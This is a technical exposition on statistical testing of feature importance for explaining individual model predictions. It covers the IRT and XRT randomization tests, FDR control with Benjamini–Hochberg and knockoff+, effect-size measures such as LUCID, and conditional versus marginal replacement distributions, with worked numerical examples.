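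In the *random-input reading*, which belongs to the IRT, the patient's own value of region $j$ also counts as a random draw. If $x_1$ really follows the standard normal distribution among patients, about 5% of them will get a p-value of at most 0.05. These rejections are all false in the random-input reading, since nothing distinguishes these patients' values from ordinary draws, but they are all correct in the fixed-input reading, because the predictor uses region 1 for every patient.

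The random-input reading therefore depends heavily on the replacement distribution. If the patient comes from the same population as the redraws, and the redraws follow the exact conditional distribution, then the null hypothesis is true for every region and every predictor. A region can be important in this sense only if its value comes from another source, such as an abnormal process that the replacement distribution leaves out. Burns and colleagues set up the simulation described under Case 4 this way.

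If the record is fixed, chance enters only through the simulation, so an analyst with enough redraws can compare the two output distributions as closely as desired. But if the record itself is random, there is only one observation of $f(x)$, and increasing $K$ only makes the estimate of its rank more precise.

### Choosing a region after seeing the input

Analysts rarely choose a region blindly. A radiologist may test the patch that looks most suspicious, or a developer the patch that a heat map highlights.

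In the random-input reading, this choice can invalidate the p-value. Suppose a record has 20 regions, the null hypothesis is true for all of them, and their p-values are independent. If an analyst picks the region with the smallest p-value, that p-value is at most 0.05 with probability $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$. *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi, 2023) addresses this problem for heat maps. It treats a highlighted region as a hypothesis that the trained network has selected, and computes the region's p-value with selective inference, a set of methods that account for the selection.

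In the fixed-input reading the choice is harmless, because the guarantee holds separately for every input, region and conditioning set, and looking at $x$ does not affect the later redraws. But if the analyst chooses by looking at the draws, for example by running the XRT on 20 regions and reporting only the smallest p-value, the chance of a false rejection can again reach 0.64. The analyst can avoid this by exploring with one batch of draws and testing the chosen region with fresh ones, or by reporting all 20 tests and correcting for their number. Stopping as soon as the p-value is small is also invalid. Teneggi and Sulam developed sequential tests, covered in a later section, that let the analyst decide along the way when to stop.

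### Correcting for many tests

The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the level $\alpha$ by the number of tests. If all the null hypotheses are true, the chance of any false rejection is at most $\alpha$. One of the patient's four features has eight conditioning sets, so each test has a level of $0.05/8 = 0.00625$ and requires $K \ge 159$. With 16 regions, one region has 32,768 conditioning sets, and $K$ must be at least 655,359.

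The false discovery rate (FDR), a less strict criterion, is the expected share of wrongly selected regions among all those selected, counted as zero when the test selects nothing. Burns and colleagues control it by applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the p-values from the IRT. The procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$. It then selects the regions with the $k$ smallest p-values.

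For example, suppose that ten regions have p-values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.06 and seven values of 0.30 or more, and that the target FDR is 0.2. The cutoffs are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and so on up to 0.20. The third p-value is the last to meet its cutoff, so the procedure selects the first three regions, even though the second p-value of 0.05 exceeds its own cutoff of 0.04. Bonferroni's correction at the same level would select only the first region, because the other p-values all exceed 0.02.

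The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the FDR if the p-values are independent. For XRT p-values in the fixed-input reading, the analyst can ensure independence by using separate draws for every test. Two regions with the same $C$ have the same null distribution, so reusing null statistics would save computation, but it would make the p-values dependent. The procedure also controls the FDR under a form of positive dependence in which, roughly, small p-values tend to occur together.

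An FDR of 0.2 is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, so more than 20% of a particular list can be wrong. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies related methods to features extracted from inside a neural network, testing them across a labelled dataset instead of for one prediction. It suggests that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", but FDR control at 10% allows a larger share of errors in some lists if others have a smaller one.

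The main practical obstacle is the number of redraws. Selecting a single region out of $m$ requires a smallest p-value of at most $\alpha/m$, so $K+1$ must be at least $m/\alpha$. For 222 image patches and a target of $\alpha = 0.2$, this means 1,109 redraws per patch and about 246,000 in total. Fewer redraws are enough if many patches have small p-values, but the analyst cannot count on this. Burns and colleagues describe the IRT as not yet feasible for large applications.

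### One redraw per region

Their faster alternative, the one-shot feature test, redraws each region only once. For each region $i$ it computes the difference

$$W_i = T(f(x)) - T(f(\widetilde X_i)),$$

where $\widetilde X_i$ is the input with region $i$ redrawn. The regions can come from one input or from many.

A single difference is weak evidence, but many differences together can be used to estimate the number of errors. In the boundary case of the null hypothesis, the real and redrawn outputs are exchangeable. Swapping them changes the sign of $W_i$ but not its size, so for an unimportant region, positive and negative differences of any size are equally likely. We can therefore estimate how many large positive differences are due to chance by counting the large negative ones. *Multiple testing* (2026) points out that this count tends to overestimate the number of false selections, because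 some important regions may also have negative differences.

For a cutoff $u > 0$, let $N_+(u)$ be the number of differences that are at least $u$, and let $N_-(u)$ be the number that are at most $-u$. The test uses the smallest cutoff, among the sizes of the observed differences, for which

$$\frac{1 + N_-(u)}{\max\{N_+(u),\, 1\}} \le \alpha,$$

and selects all regions with $W_i \ge u$. If no cutoff satisfies the inequality, it selects nothing. Burns and colleagues give this rule in their Theorem 1, while the pseudocode in the same paper prints a different inequality, so anyone who implements the test should follow the theorem. The rule itself comes from *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014), which calls it knockoff+ and uses it to select variables in a regression.

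Suppose the ten differences are 3.1, 2.7, 2.4, 1.9, 1.6, −1.2, 0.9, 0.5, −0.4 and −0.2, and $\alpha = 0.2$. At $u = 1.6$ there are five positive differences and no negative ones, so the ratio is 1/5 and the cutoff is allowed. At $u = 0.9$ there are six positive differences and one negative one, so the ratio is 2/6, which exceeds $\alpha$. Smaller cutoffs also fail the inequality, so the test selects the first five regions.

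*Data-driven sparse identification of governing PDEs via knockoff filters and multi-criteria trade-offs* (2026) writes out the core of the proof in a few lines. Let $V_+$ and $V_-$ be the counts $N_+$ and $N_-$ restricted to unimportant regions. At the chosen cutoff, $N_+ \ge (1+N_-)/\alpha \ge (1+V_-)/\alpha$, so the share of false selections satisfies

$$\frac{V_+}{N_+} \le \alpha\,\frac{V_+}{1+V_-}.$$

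We still need to show that the last fraction has a mean of at most 1. If the cutoff is fixed and $n$ unimportant regions have differences of at least that size, then $V_+$ and $V_-$ are the numbers of heads and tails in $n$ fair coin tosses. The fraction then has a mean of $1 - 2^{-n}$, which is below 1.

The actual cutoff depends on the data, so the proof needs one more step. Zhang (2026), in *Mirror and knockoff+ thresholds under dependence*, imagines sorting the unimportant regions by the size of their differences and revealing their signs one at a time. If the signs are independent, each one is a coin toss whatever came before, and choosing where to stop cannot raise the mean of the fraction above 1. The guarantee also holds if the signs of unimportant regions are more often negative than positive, as long as they are independent given the sizes.

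The 1 in the numerator again keeps the estimated error rate from being too low. Without it, a single positive difference would give an estimate of zero, so a test of one unimportant region would select that region half of the time.

But the same 1 also prevents the test from selecting just a few regions. Even with no negative differences, the ratio is $1/N_+$, so the test needs at least five selections at $\alpha = 0.2$ and ten at $\alpha = 0.1$. If the fifth difference in the example were negative, the first four would give a ratio of 1/4, and the test would select nothing. For the patient with four features, it can never select anything at $\alpha = 0.2$. *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration* (2022) calls the resulting loss of power when few variables are important the "threshold phenomenon". For linear regression, it proposes an additional test that can select variables the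 original test left out. Someone explaining a single prediction usually wants a short list of regions, so this limit matters more here than in genetics.

### Regions of the same input

The one-shot test's guarantee assumes that the differences are independent, but all differences from the same input share the term $f(x)$. Whether this is a problem depends on the predictor.

The differences $f(x) - f(\widetilde X_i)$ are independent when the predictor adds up separate contributions from independent regions and the output itself is the statistic. In that case, all contributions except the one from region $i$ cancel in each difference.

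An artificial predictor shows the opposite extreme. Let each region be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and let $f$ return the fractional part of their sum. Redrawing any region gives an independent output, also uniform between 0 and 1, so the null hypothesis of the IRT is true for every region. If $f(x)$ is 0.9, about 90% of the redrawn outputs are lower. With many regions, there are then about nine positive differences for each negative one, and the one-shot test at $\alpha = 0.2$ selects nearly 90% of the regions, all wrongly. This failure occurs whenever $f(x)$ is clearly above one half, so the FDR approaches 0.5 as the number of regions grows. Zhang proves the same limit for normally distributed scores with any fixed positive correlation when all null hypotheses are true.

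The IRT with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does much better on this predictor. With many redraws, every region's p-value is close to $1 - f(x)$, so the procedure selects the regions only when $f(x)$ is about 0.8 or higher. This happens 20% of the time, so the FDR is about 0.2, as intended. The one-shot test takes less computation but relies more on independence.

Real predictors probably lie between these extremes. Pooling a few regions from each of many independent inputs limits the problem, because only differences from the same input share a value of $f(x)$. The problem remains when an analyst tests hundreds of patches from a single scan, since all the differences then share one value.

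### The simulations and the ImageNet experiment

Burns and colleagues tested both methods in simulations with a target FDR of 0.2. Their predictors included the sum of absolute values (Case 4) and the discontinuous model with pairs of features (Case 5). The features were independent in some simulations and correlated in others.

Both tests kept the FDR at about the target of 0.2. In one setting the one-shot test had an FDR of 0.212, which may be due to chance in a finite simulation. These rates apply to the random-input reading. In the fixed-input reading with all other features in $C$, every feature of the sum is important, so no selection could be false.

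The power of the tests varied with the predictor. The sum with independent features is a favourable case, because an important feature, drawn from $N(4,1)$, typically adds about 4 to the output, while its replacement adds only about 0.8. The tests had almost no power with the discontinuous model and correlated features. A likely reason is that a redrawn value tends to stay close to the original when the other features help to predict it. The redrawn value then often lies on the same side of the threshold of 3, so the output does not change, and the tie counts as evidence for the null hypothesis.

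In these simulations, both tests had high power relative to existing explanation methods. Methods that only score each feature provide no cutoff for deciding which features are important, so such comparisons need some care. In a simulation, the researcher knows the right answer and can set each method's cutoff so that all of them have the same error rate before comparing their power. A user with a real scan doesn't know the right answer and can't set the cutoff this way. The tests' cutoff comes with a stated error rate, which is an advantage even over a scoring method that ranks features equally well.

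Burns and colleagues applied the one-shot test to 50 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They redrew patches of the pictures with an inpainting model, which fills in missing parts of an image. The section on replacement distributions covers what happens when the model does this badly. The test selected 72 of 222 patches that people had drawn by hand (32%) and 50 of 169 patches from an automatic method (30%). The section on language models covers their tests on film reviews.

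Burns and colleagues say that the selected features explain the predictions intuitively. This judgement by eye cannot confirm the error rate, because nobody knows which patches mattered to the network. A patch may seem intuitive because people would use it to recognize the object, even if the network did not.

Each picture also has only about four hand-drawn patches, but at a target FDR of 0.2 the one-shot test must select at least five patches to select any. For most pictures, the test could therefore select patches only if they were pooled with patches from other pictures. The FDR guarantee would then apply to the pooled list, so every patch selected in one particular picture could be wrong without violating it.

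## The size of a change as distinct from its statistical significance

A small p-value is evidence that fixing region $j$ changes the output distribution, but not that the change is large enough to matter. In a clinical trial, very small effects usually go undetected because patients are expensive to recruit. The explanation randomization test (XRT) has no such limit, because the analyst can always generate more synthetic draws. Its null hypothesis is that the two output distributions are exactly equal, which is false for almost any region that a neural network takes as input. With enough draws and a suitable statistic, the test will therefore reject the null for almost any such region, however little it changes the output.

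Suppose a patient's risk score has a mean of 0.300 when only blood pressure and weight are fixed, and 0.301 when age is fixed too, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both cases. A difference of 0.001 is unlikely to affect any medical decision. If the statistic is the mean and the number of repetitions $K$ is large, the chance of rejecting the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level still rises towards 100% as the sample size $L$ grows.

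| $L$ | Chance of rejection |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 26% |
| 100,000 | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% |

Teneggi and colleagues give the limit. As $L$ grows without bound, both means settle at their expected values, and the p-value becomes

$$\hat p = \left(\frac{1}{K+1}\right)^{\mathbf 1[\gamma > 0]},$$

where $\gamma$ is the marginal contribution of region $j$, and the exponent is 1 if $\gamma$ is positive and 0 otherwise. With $K = 99$, contributions of 0.001 and 0.5 both end up with a p-value of 0.01, so the p-value cannot rank regions by size. (For $\gamma = 0$ the formula gives 1, because the two limits tie, although the means rarely tie when $L$ is finite.)

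These rejections are correct. If age had no effect on the output distribution, the test would reject in at most 5% of runs for any number of draws $L$. This guarantee covers the noise from random redrawing, but ruling out that noise shows little when the analyst can make it as small as desired.

A small $L$ hides the problem by acting as an unstated tolerance for small differences. With $L = 100$, the test has 80% power to detect a difference in means of about a quarter of a standard deviation, and with $L = 10{,}000$ it has the same power for a difference one tenth as large. Two analysts could reach different conclusions about the same patient only because one had the computing power to use a larger $L$. A large $L$ can also make the test reject because of a slight error in the replacement distribution.

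### Tolerances and intervals

An analyst can instead build a tolerance into the null hypothesis, such as $\gamma \le 0.02$ if a smaller change in risk would not affect treatment. Subtracting 0.02 from $t$ and ranking it as before does not give a valid test, because the outputs may be more spread out on one side of the comparison than the other.

A confidence interval for $\gamma$ avoids this difficulty. If the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the analyst makes $L$ independent draws on each side, Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of averages, implies that the observed difference in means is within

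$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{L}}$$

of $\gamma$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. For $\alpha = 0.05$, this margin is 0.061 with $L = 1{,}000$ and 0.006 with $L = 100{,}000$. If the whole interval lies above 0.02, age raises the mean score by more than the tolerance. If it lies between −0.02 and 0.02, the effect on the mean is negligible, a conclusion that a test of exact equality can never support. In the example above, 100,000 draws would give an interval from about −0.005 to 0.007. The analyst would call the effect negligible, although the XRT would reject the null 94% of the time.

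*AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2026) combines a p-value with an effect size for a related question about a whole population. The method replaces a feature with a constant, such as its mean in the training data, and measures how much the predictor's error increases on each labelled test case. The null hypothesis is that the median increase is zero or negative. A sign test, which uses only whether the error rose or fell in each case, gives the p-value, and the median with its confidence interval gives the size. A tiny positive median would still be significant in a large enough test set, but the interval would lie close to zero, showing that the effect was small.

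### Three measures of size

The difference in means is the simplest measure of how much region $j$ changes the output. *Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two output distributions assign to the same set of outputs, and it ranges from 0 to 1. The *expected squared change* is the average squared difference between $f(x)$ and the output with region $j$ redrawn and everything else fixed.

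The following table compares them for region 1 when $C$ contains all the other regions. Case 1 is the scan with two possible lesions, and Case 4 is the predictor $f(x) = x_1$ with $X_1$ standard normal.

| Input | Difference in means | Total variation distance | Expected squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, lesions in both regions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 1, lesion in region 1 only | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
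| Case 4, $x_1 = 0$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Case 4, $x_1 = 2$ | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Case 4 with $f(x) = x_1/1000$, $x_1 = 0$ | 0 | 1 | 0.000001 |

The three measures agree in Case 1 because the output is always 0 or 1 and fixing region 1 makes it 1. In Case 4, the difference in means misses the loss of spread at $x_1 = 0$. Total variation distance detects this loss, but it takes its maximum value in all three rows, even when the predictor hardly responds to region 1, because a single number and a continuous distribution have no overlap, however close their values are. A tolerance based on total variation distance would therefore not help with a network whose risk score moves from 0.83120 to 0.83121.

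Total variation distance is more informative for smaller conditioning sets, where the output varies in both of the distributions being compared. For the scan with two lesions and $C$ empty, for example, it is 0.49, the same as the difference in means. But for continuous outputs, no number of draws can give a useful upper bound on the distance without further assumptions. The analyst can avoid this problem by sorting risk scores into bands such as low, medium and high, but this ignores changes within a band.

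The expected squared change reflects a loss of spread and depends on the output's scale. Its square root is in the same units as the output, so the last row corresponds to a typical change of 0.001 in the score.

### LUCID and its two components

Wang and colleagues base their local score, LUCID ("Local Understanding of Covariate Importance with conditional Density estimation"), on this kind of average change. They estimate it by drawing $M$ plausible values of one feature given all the others, running the predictor on each, and averaging the discrepancies from $f(x)$. A larger $M$ makes the estimate more precise but does not change the quantity it estimates, whereas a larger $L$ can lower the XRT's p-value to its minimum.

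The split into dispersion and displacement, introduced in Case 4, follows from a short calculation. Let $Y'$ be the output with the feature redrawn, and let $m$ be its mean. Then

$$\mathbb E\big[(Y' - f(x))^2\big] = \mathbb E\big[(Y'-m)^2\big] + (m - f(x))^2 + 2\,(m-f(x))\,\mathbb E[Y'-m].$$

The last term is zero because $Y' - m$ has mean zero. The remaining terms are the variance of the redrawn outputs (dispersion) and the squared distance of the actual output from their mean (displacement).

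A score of zero can mean that the model does not respond to the feature or that the other features determine the feature's value. To help distinguish these explanations, Wang and colleagues estimate how much of each feature's variance the other features explain. A small score suggests that the model responds little to the feature if that share is low, but if the share is high, the score may be small only because the redrawn values could not vary much.

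LUCID is also related to leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO), which compares the predictor with a second model that lacks the feature. Suppose the second model's output is the mean of the redrawn outputs, which is the best prediction of $f(x)$ from the other features under squared loss. The squared difference between the two models' outputs is then the displacement, and LUCID is the sum of this displacement and the dispersion. Averaged over a population, LUCID is twice LOCO, so both rank features in the same order, although the orders can differ for a single input.

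Wang and colleagues show this with the predictor

$$f(x) = x_1 + 20 \cdot \mathbf 1[x_2 \text{ is extreme}],$$

where $x_2$ is extreme in 2% of cases. Take a case with $x_1 = 1$ and an ordinary $x_2$. Redrawing $x_2$ raises the average output by only 0.4, so its displacement is 0.16. But 2% of the redraws add 20 to the output, which gives a dispersion of 7.84 and a total score of 8. The feature $x_1$ has mean 0 and, depending on the sign of $x_2$, a variance of 1 or 2. Its displacement is therefore 1, and its total score is 2 or 3. LOCO ranks $x_1$ first and LUCID ranks $x_2$ first. The two rankings disagree in 67.4% of cases. Which one is more useful depends on whether a rare jump that did not happen should count as part of the explanation.

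The second model will also differ from the ideal one because it learns from limited data, so LOCO mixes the effect of losing the feature with the effect of retraining.

### Features that are inactive at the input

In another simulation, the features are three independent standard normal variables, and the predictor switches between two of them:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x_1 & \text{if } x_3 > 0,\\ x_2 & \text{if } x_3 \le 0.\end{cases}$$

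The exact LUCID score of $x_1$ is $x_1^2 + 1$ when $x_3$ is positive and 0 otherwise. All three features have an average score of 1, so a global ranking would not show that the predictor never uses $x_1$ and $x_2$ together.

Wang and colleagues also applied LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, and two versions of SHAP, which estimate Shapley values with different replacement distributions. All three gave $x_1$ a nonzero score at every input where it was inactive. LIME did so because a linear model cannot represent the switch, and the SHAP versions because they average over conditioning sets that leave out $x_3$.

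The exact Shapley value shows how large this effect can be. When $x_3$ is negative, adding $x_1$ to a conditioning set without $x_3$ changes the mean output by $x_1/2$, because the sign of $x_3$ is not yet fixed. Adding it to a set that contains $x_3$ changes nothing. Each kind of set has half of the total weight, so the Shapley value of $x_1$ is $x_1/4$. For an input with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_3 = -1$, this value is 0.5, although changing $x_1$ alone could not affect the output.

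Wang and colleagues describe such scores as importance leaking into the inactive region. The scores do mislead someone who wants to know what the predictor used at this input. But the Shapley value also covers cases where $x_3$ is unknown, and in those cases $x_1$ does carry information about the output. Likewise, the null hypothesis that $x_1$ is locally unimportant is false when $C$ is empty and true when $C$ contains $x_3$. The experiment therefore shows that SHAP measures something other than what the predictor used at this input, more than it shows a flaw in how SHAP measures it.

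### A group that scores more than its members

Wang and colleagues used 8,645 hourly records from 2011 for the bicycle study. They trained models to predict rentals from the hour, working-day status, temperature, humidity and season, and explained each record with a model that had not been trained on it.

On working days, the importance of the hour peaked sharply during the morning and evening commutes, a pattern largely absent on other days. The score's two components, displacement and dispersion, help to explain the peaks. During a working-day commute, the predicted number of rentals was well above the average for other plausible hours, so displacement dominated. Around midday the prediction was closer to that average, and dispersion made up a larger share of the score. Over all records, dispersion accounted for 51.3% of the hour's score and displacement for 48.7%, close to the equal split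 the theory predicts.

Wang and colleagues also redrew temperature, humidity and season together. At night, the group score and the sum of the three individual scores were both small. During the day, especially in the evening rush hour, the group score was substantially higher than that sum. The gap was similar for temperature and season as a pair, and much smaller for the other two pairs.

The gap is partly due to the correlation between the features, as described under Case 3. For example, let $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$, where both features are standard normal with correlation 0.9. Each feature has an average score of $2(1 - 0.9^2) = 0.38$, so the two add up to 0.76. Redrawing both together gives an average score of $2\operatorname{Var}(X_1 + X_2) = 7.6$, ten times as much. With a correlation of −0.9, the group score is 0.4, less than the sum of 0.76, because joint changes in the two features mostly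 cancel.

Correlation is not the only possible cause. The two lesions in Case 1 are independent and each scores 0, but the pair scores 0.49.

To judge which features overlap, Wang and colleagues calculated how much the features in a group help predict each other beyond what the features outside the group already predict. On average, temperature and season reduced each other's remaining variation by 45%, and humidity and season by 5.4%. They recommend combining these numbers with knowledge of the subject to form groups, rather than using them as an automatic rule.

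### How reliable the scores are

LUCID requires the conditional distribution of the tested feature, which the analyst usually has to estimate. Wang and colleagues prove that if the loss cannot exceed $B$, and the estimated distribution is within total variation distance $\delta$ of the true one for a given input, the score is off by at most $2B\delta$. For outputs between 0 and 1 under squared loss, $B$ is 1, so a distance of 0.01 can shift the score by at most 0.02. This limit is loose for small effects, since a score of 0.02 corresponds to a typical change of about 0.14 in the output.

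They also compute credible intervals, which are ranges that should contain the true score with a stated probability according to a Bayesian model of the conditional distribution. In five simulations with known scores, they counted how often the intervals for $x_1$ contained the true value. (They also compared several ways of estimating the conditional distribution, a choice that the next section discusses.)

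| Simulation | Coverage of 90% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor switches between two features | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| Two features with correlation 0.9 | 91.7% | 95.8% |
| Spread of $x_1$ depends on $x_2$ | 91.3% | 92.9% |
| Mean of $x_1$ depends on the signs of two other features | 93.2% | 95.6% |
| Predictor with a rare jump of 20 | 97.1% | 98.5% |

Coverage was at or above the stated level except for the 95% intervals in the third simulation. Wang and colleagues left out inputs where $x_1$ was inactive. The estimated score is exactly zero for those inputs, so including them would have raised the coverage without testing anything.

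These percentages are averages over many inputs, so they do not guarantee the same coverage for any particular input. Wang and colleagues attribute the shortfall in the third simulation mainly to the tails, where observations are sparse. A patient with an unusual record may therefore get an interval with lower coverage than the averages in the table, and such patients are often the ones whose predictions need explaining.

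The intervals also cannot replace a test of the null hypothesis. LUCID averages discrepancies that are never negative, so any feature with even a slight influence has a positive score, and its interval will usually lie above zero. The analyst has to decide how large a score must be to matter, and can then check whether the whole interval lies above that value.

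## The distribution from which the missing regions are drawn

The definition of the completed input requires a *conditional draw*, such as the weight of another adult of the same height when a patient's weight is missing. Many explanation methods use a simpler *marginal draw* or *constant filler*. A marginal draw here is the weight of any adult, regardless of the patient's height. A constant filler is the same value every time, such as the average weight in the training data or, for an image, a grey patch.

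The choice of distribution can reverse the conclusion about whether a region mattered, as Cases 2 and 3 show. In Case 2, the two regions are standard normal with correlation 0.8, the predictor uses only region 2, and the input is $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 1$. In Case 3, the two regions are always equal, the predictor uses only region 1, and both regions equal 2 in this input. The constant filler is 0, the mean.

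| Tested region | $C$ | Does $f$ use it? | Constant | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 2, region 1 | empty | no | unimportant | unimportant | important |
| Case 2, region 2 | empty | yes | important | important | important |
| Case 3, region 1 | {region 2} | yes | important | important | unimportant |
| Case 3, region 2 | empty | no | unimportant | unimportant | important |

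The conditional column follows from the earlier analysis of the two cases. In the first row, a marginal draw of region 2 does not depend on $x_1$, so the output follows $N(0,1)$ whether or not region 1 is fixed. In the third row, a marginal draw of region 1 can differ from 2, so fixing region 1 changes the output distribution.

The constant and marginal columns match what the predictor uses in all four rows. One direction of this agreement holds for every predictor. If $f$ does not use region $j$, then region $j$ is unimportant for every $C$ under these two fillers. The analyst fills the other missing regions in the same way whether or not region $j$ is fixed, so fixing it cannot change the output of $f$.

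A constant filler can make a region that $f$ uses look unimportant. If $x_2$ were 0 in Case 2, the filler would replace 0 with 0, and the only region that determines the output would look unimportant. For the same reason, a black filler hides the importance of every black area in a scan. A constant also removes all randomness, as in the blood-smear study, so there is no distribution left to test.

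Marginal draws are still random, but they create inputs that never occur. In the third row, they give the same patient two different weights. Consider a second predictor, $g(x) = x_1 + 100\,(x_1 - x_2)$, which equals $f$ on every real record because $x_1 = x_2$. With region 2 fixed at 2 and region 1 drawn from its marginal distribution, the output of $f$ follows $N(0,1)$, while the output of $g$ has a mean of −200 and a standard deviation of 101. Training would not have prevented this difference, because it never appears on real records.

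Strong correlation has a similar effect. If two standard normal features have correlation 0.9, they differ by more than 2 in about eight in a million real inputs. If the analyst redraws one of them from its marginal distribution, they differ by more than 2 in about 16% of the resulting inputs.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about which distribution the replacements should be drawn from. Burns and colleagues allow any replacement distribution in their null hypothesis, but argue that the completed inputs should be ones that could occur in the data. A model has learned only from such inputs, and research on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to mislead a model) suggests that its behaviour on other inputs can be counterintuitive. A measure of importance based on that behaviour may be misleading.

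Teneggi and colleagues also require replacements to come from the distribution on which the model was trained. They cite *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, by Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), and *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, by Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021), which both use conditional draws for Shapley values. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021) make a related criticism of permutation importance in *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*. Shuffling a column of a table is a marginal draw, and it forces the model to make predictions for combinations of values it has rarely or never seen. In the bicycle study, for example, a marginal draw takes the replacement temperature from the same pool in winter and summer.

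Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020), in *Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI*, defend marginal draws with a causal argument. They distinguish the patient from the numbers entered into the program. Typing in a weight of 95 kg changes only that input, and the height entered stays the same even though heavier patients tend to be taller. To learn what the program does with an input, we should therefore set that input by hand and let the others follow their usual distribution, as a marginal draw does. A conditional draw instead treats the fixed value as evidence about the patient, which is why region 1 counts as important in Case 2 although the predictor never uses it.

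*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) concludes that the right choice between conditional and marginal draws depends on the purpose. Suppose a lender's table contains each applicant's ethnicity and postcode, the two are correlated, and the model uses only the postcode. With $C$ empty, ethnicity is important under conditional draws and unimportant under marginal draws. A regulator who wants to know whether an applicant's ethnicity helps to predict the score therefore needs conditional draws, while an engineer who wants to know whether the model uses the ethnicity column needs marginal draws.

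Part of the disagreement disappears when $C$ contains all the other regions, because an unused region is then unimportant with any filler, as noted under Case 2. The objection that conditional draws give importance to unused regions therefore applies only when $C$ is smaller, as it is in the explanation randomization test (XRT) and Shapley values but not in the interpretability randomization test (IRT) or LUCID.

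The remaining problem for large $C$ is the one in Case 3, where conditional draws hide a region that the model uses. Wang and colleagues give an example in which this effect grows gradually with correlation. For $f(x) = x_1$ and two standard normal features with correlation $\rho$, the average LUCID score of $x_1$ under conditional draws is $2(1-\rho^2)$, which describes how much $x_1$ adds once $x_2$ is known. This is 2 for independent features, 0.38 for $\rho = 0.9$, and close to 0 for near-duplicates. With marginal draws, the average describes how strongly the output responds to $x_1$ and is 2 whatever the correlation.

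Recent work on feature importance mostly favours conditional draws. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) state their position in the title *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. Blesch, Koenen and colleagues (2025) draw conditional replacements from a generative model. In *Semi-knockoffs*, Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026) describe extrapolation as a weakness of marginal permutation. However, according to Wang and colleagues, CLIQUE, a local method published in 2026, ignores the dependence between the redrawn feature and the others.

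These methods redraw one feature and keep all the others, so they never assign importance to an unused feature. Their results are therefore less informative about small conditioning sets, where conditional draws do assign importance to unused regions and the causal argument for marginal draws is stronger.

### Conditional draws for images and tables

The analyst can easily make a marginal draw by copying the missing entries from a randomly chosen row of the table. Conditional draws usually require a second model, the *sampler*, which has to learn how the missing regions depend on the fixed ones.

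For images, the sampler is an inpainting model, like the one Burns and colleagues used to redraw boxes of pixels in the ImageNet pictures. Newer inpainting systems use diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in many small steps. To fill a gap, the program can reset the known pixels to their observed values during this process, adding a suitable amount of noise, so that the new pixels fit the known ones. Different starting noise gives a different fill. This procedure only approximates the conditional distribution.

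The tests need fills that are realistic and occur with the right frequencies. In Case 1, a region contains a lesion with probability 0.3. A sampler that paints a lesion in only 10% of its fills could give the wrong output distribution even if every fill looks perfect.

An inpainting model that always fills the same gap the same way is worse still. In the IRT, all $K$ redrawn outputs are equal, so the p-value is $1/(K+1)$ if $f(x)$ exceeds this common output and 1 if it does not. If half of all ordinary patches give a higher output than their fill, the test rejects for half of them at any level of $1/(K+1)$ or above.

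Burns and colleagues suggest screening the fills with another model that judges how realistic they are, such as a network trained to tell real images from generated ones. This can remove obvious failures, but the accepted fills may still occur with the wrong frequencies. They expect samplers to be easier to build in many scientific and medical applications, where the inputs are often simpler than photographs.

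For tables, Wang and colleagues compare several ways to redraw one feature given all the others:

- *Pooled residuals.* A regression predicts the tested feature from the others. The replacement is this prediction plus the prediction error of a randomly chosen case.
- *Subgroups.* A decision tree sorts the cases into groups with similar values of the other features, and the replacement comes from the same group.
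- *Adversarial random forests.* A forest of decision trees learns to distinguish real rows from synthetic ones, and the synthetic rows improve until it no longer can. The trees then provide a model of the whole table, from which the analyst can draw missing entries given any others.
- *Direct density estimation.* A model learns the full conditional distribution of the tested feature.

Their own sampler, DR-BART, belongs to the last group. It builds a replacement for feature $j$ from the other features $x_{-j}$ as

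$$Z' = m(x_{-j}, U) + s(x_{-j}, U)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $U$ is uniform between 0 and 1, $\varepsilon$ is standard normal, and sums of decision trees represent the functions $m$ and $s$. The sampler draws $U$, looks up a center $m$ and a spread $s$, and adds normal noise. The spread can therefore differ between patients, and because $U$ moves the center, the distribution can have several peaks. Fitting the model is slow, but the analyst can reuse it for every patient.

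### Arbitrary conditioning sets

The XRT is more demanding because it has to redraw any combination of missing regions given any others. Wang and colleagues face a small version of this problem when they redraw a group of features. They draw the features one at a time, each given everything outside the group and the new values already drawn, so that the new values also fit each other.

The same approach can work for the XRT. If $C$ contains blood pressure and weight, the analyst draws an age given these two, then a height given these two and the new age. Each conditioning set needs its own model for the next missing feature, so $n$ regions require $2^n - 1$ models. A record with four features requires 15, and an image with 16 regions requires 65,535.

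A single model of the joint distribution avoids this. If all the features are jointly normal, one formula gives the conditional distribution for every $C$. Adversarial random forests and diffusion models are more flexible alternatives. However, a joint model has to describe how all the regions vary together, which becomes harder as their number grows. Small conditioning sets are also difficult, since a sampler given only one patch of a scan has to generate almost the whole image.

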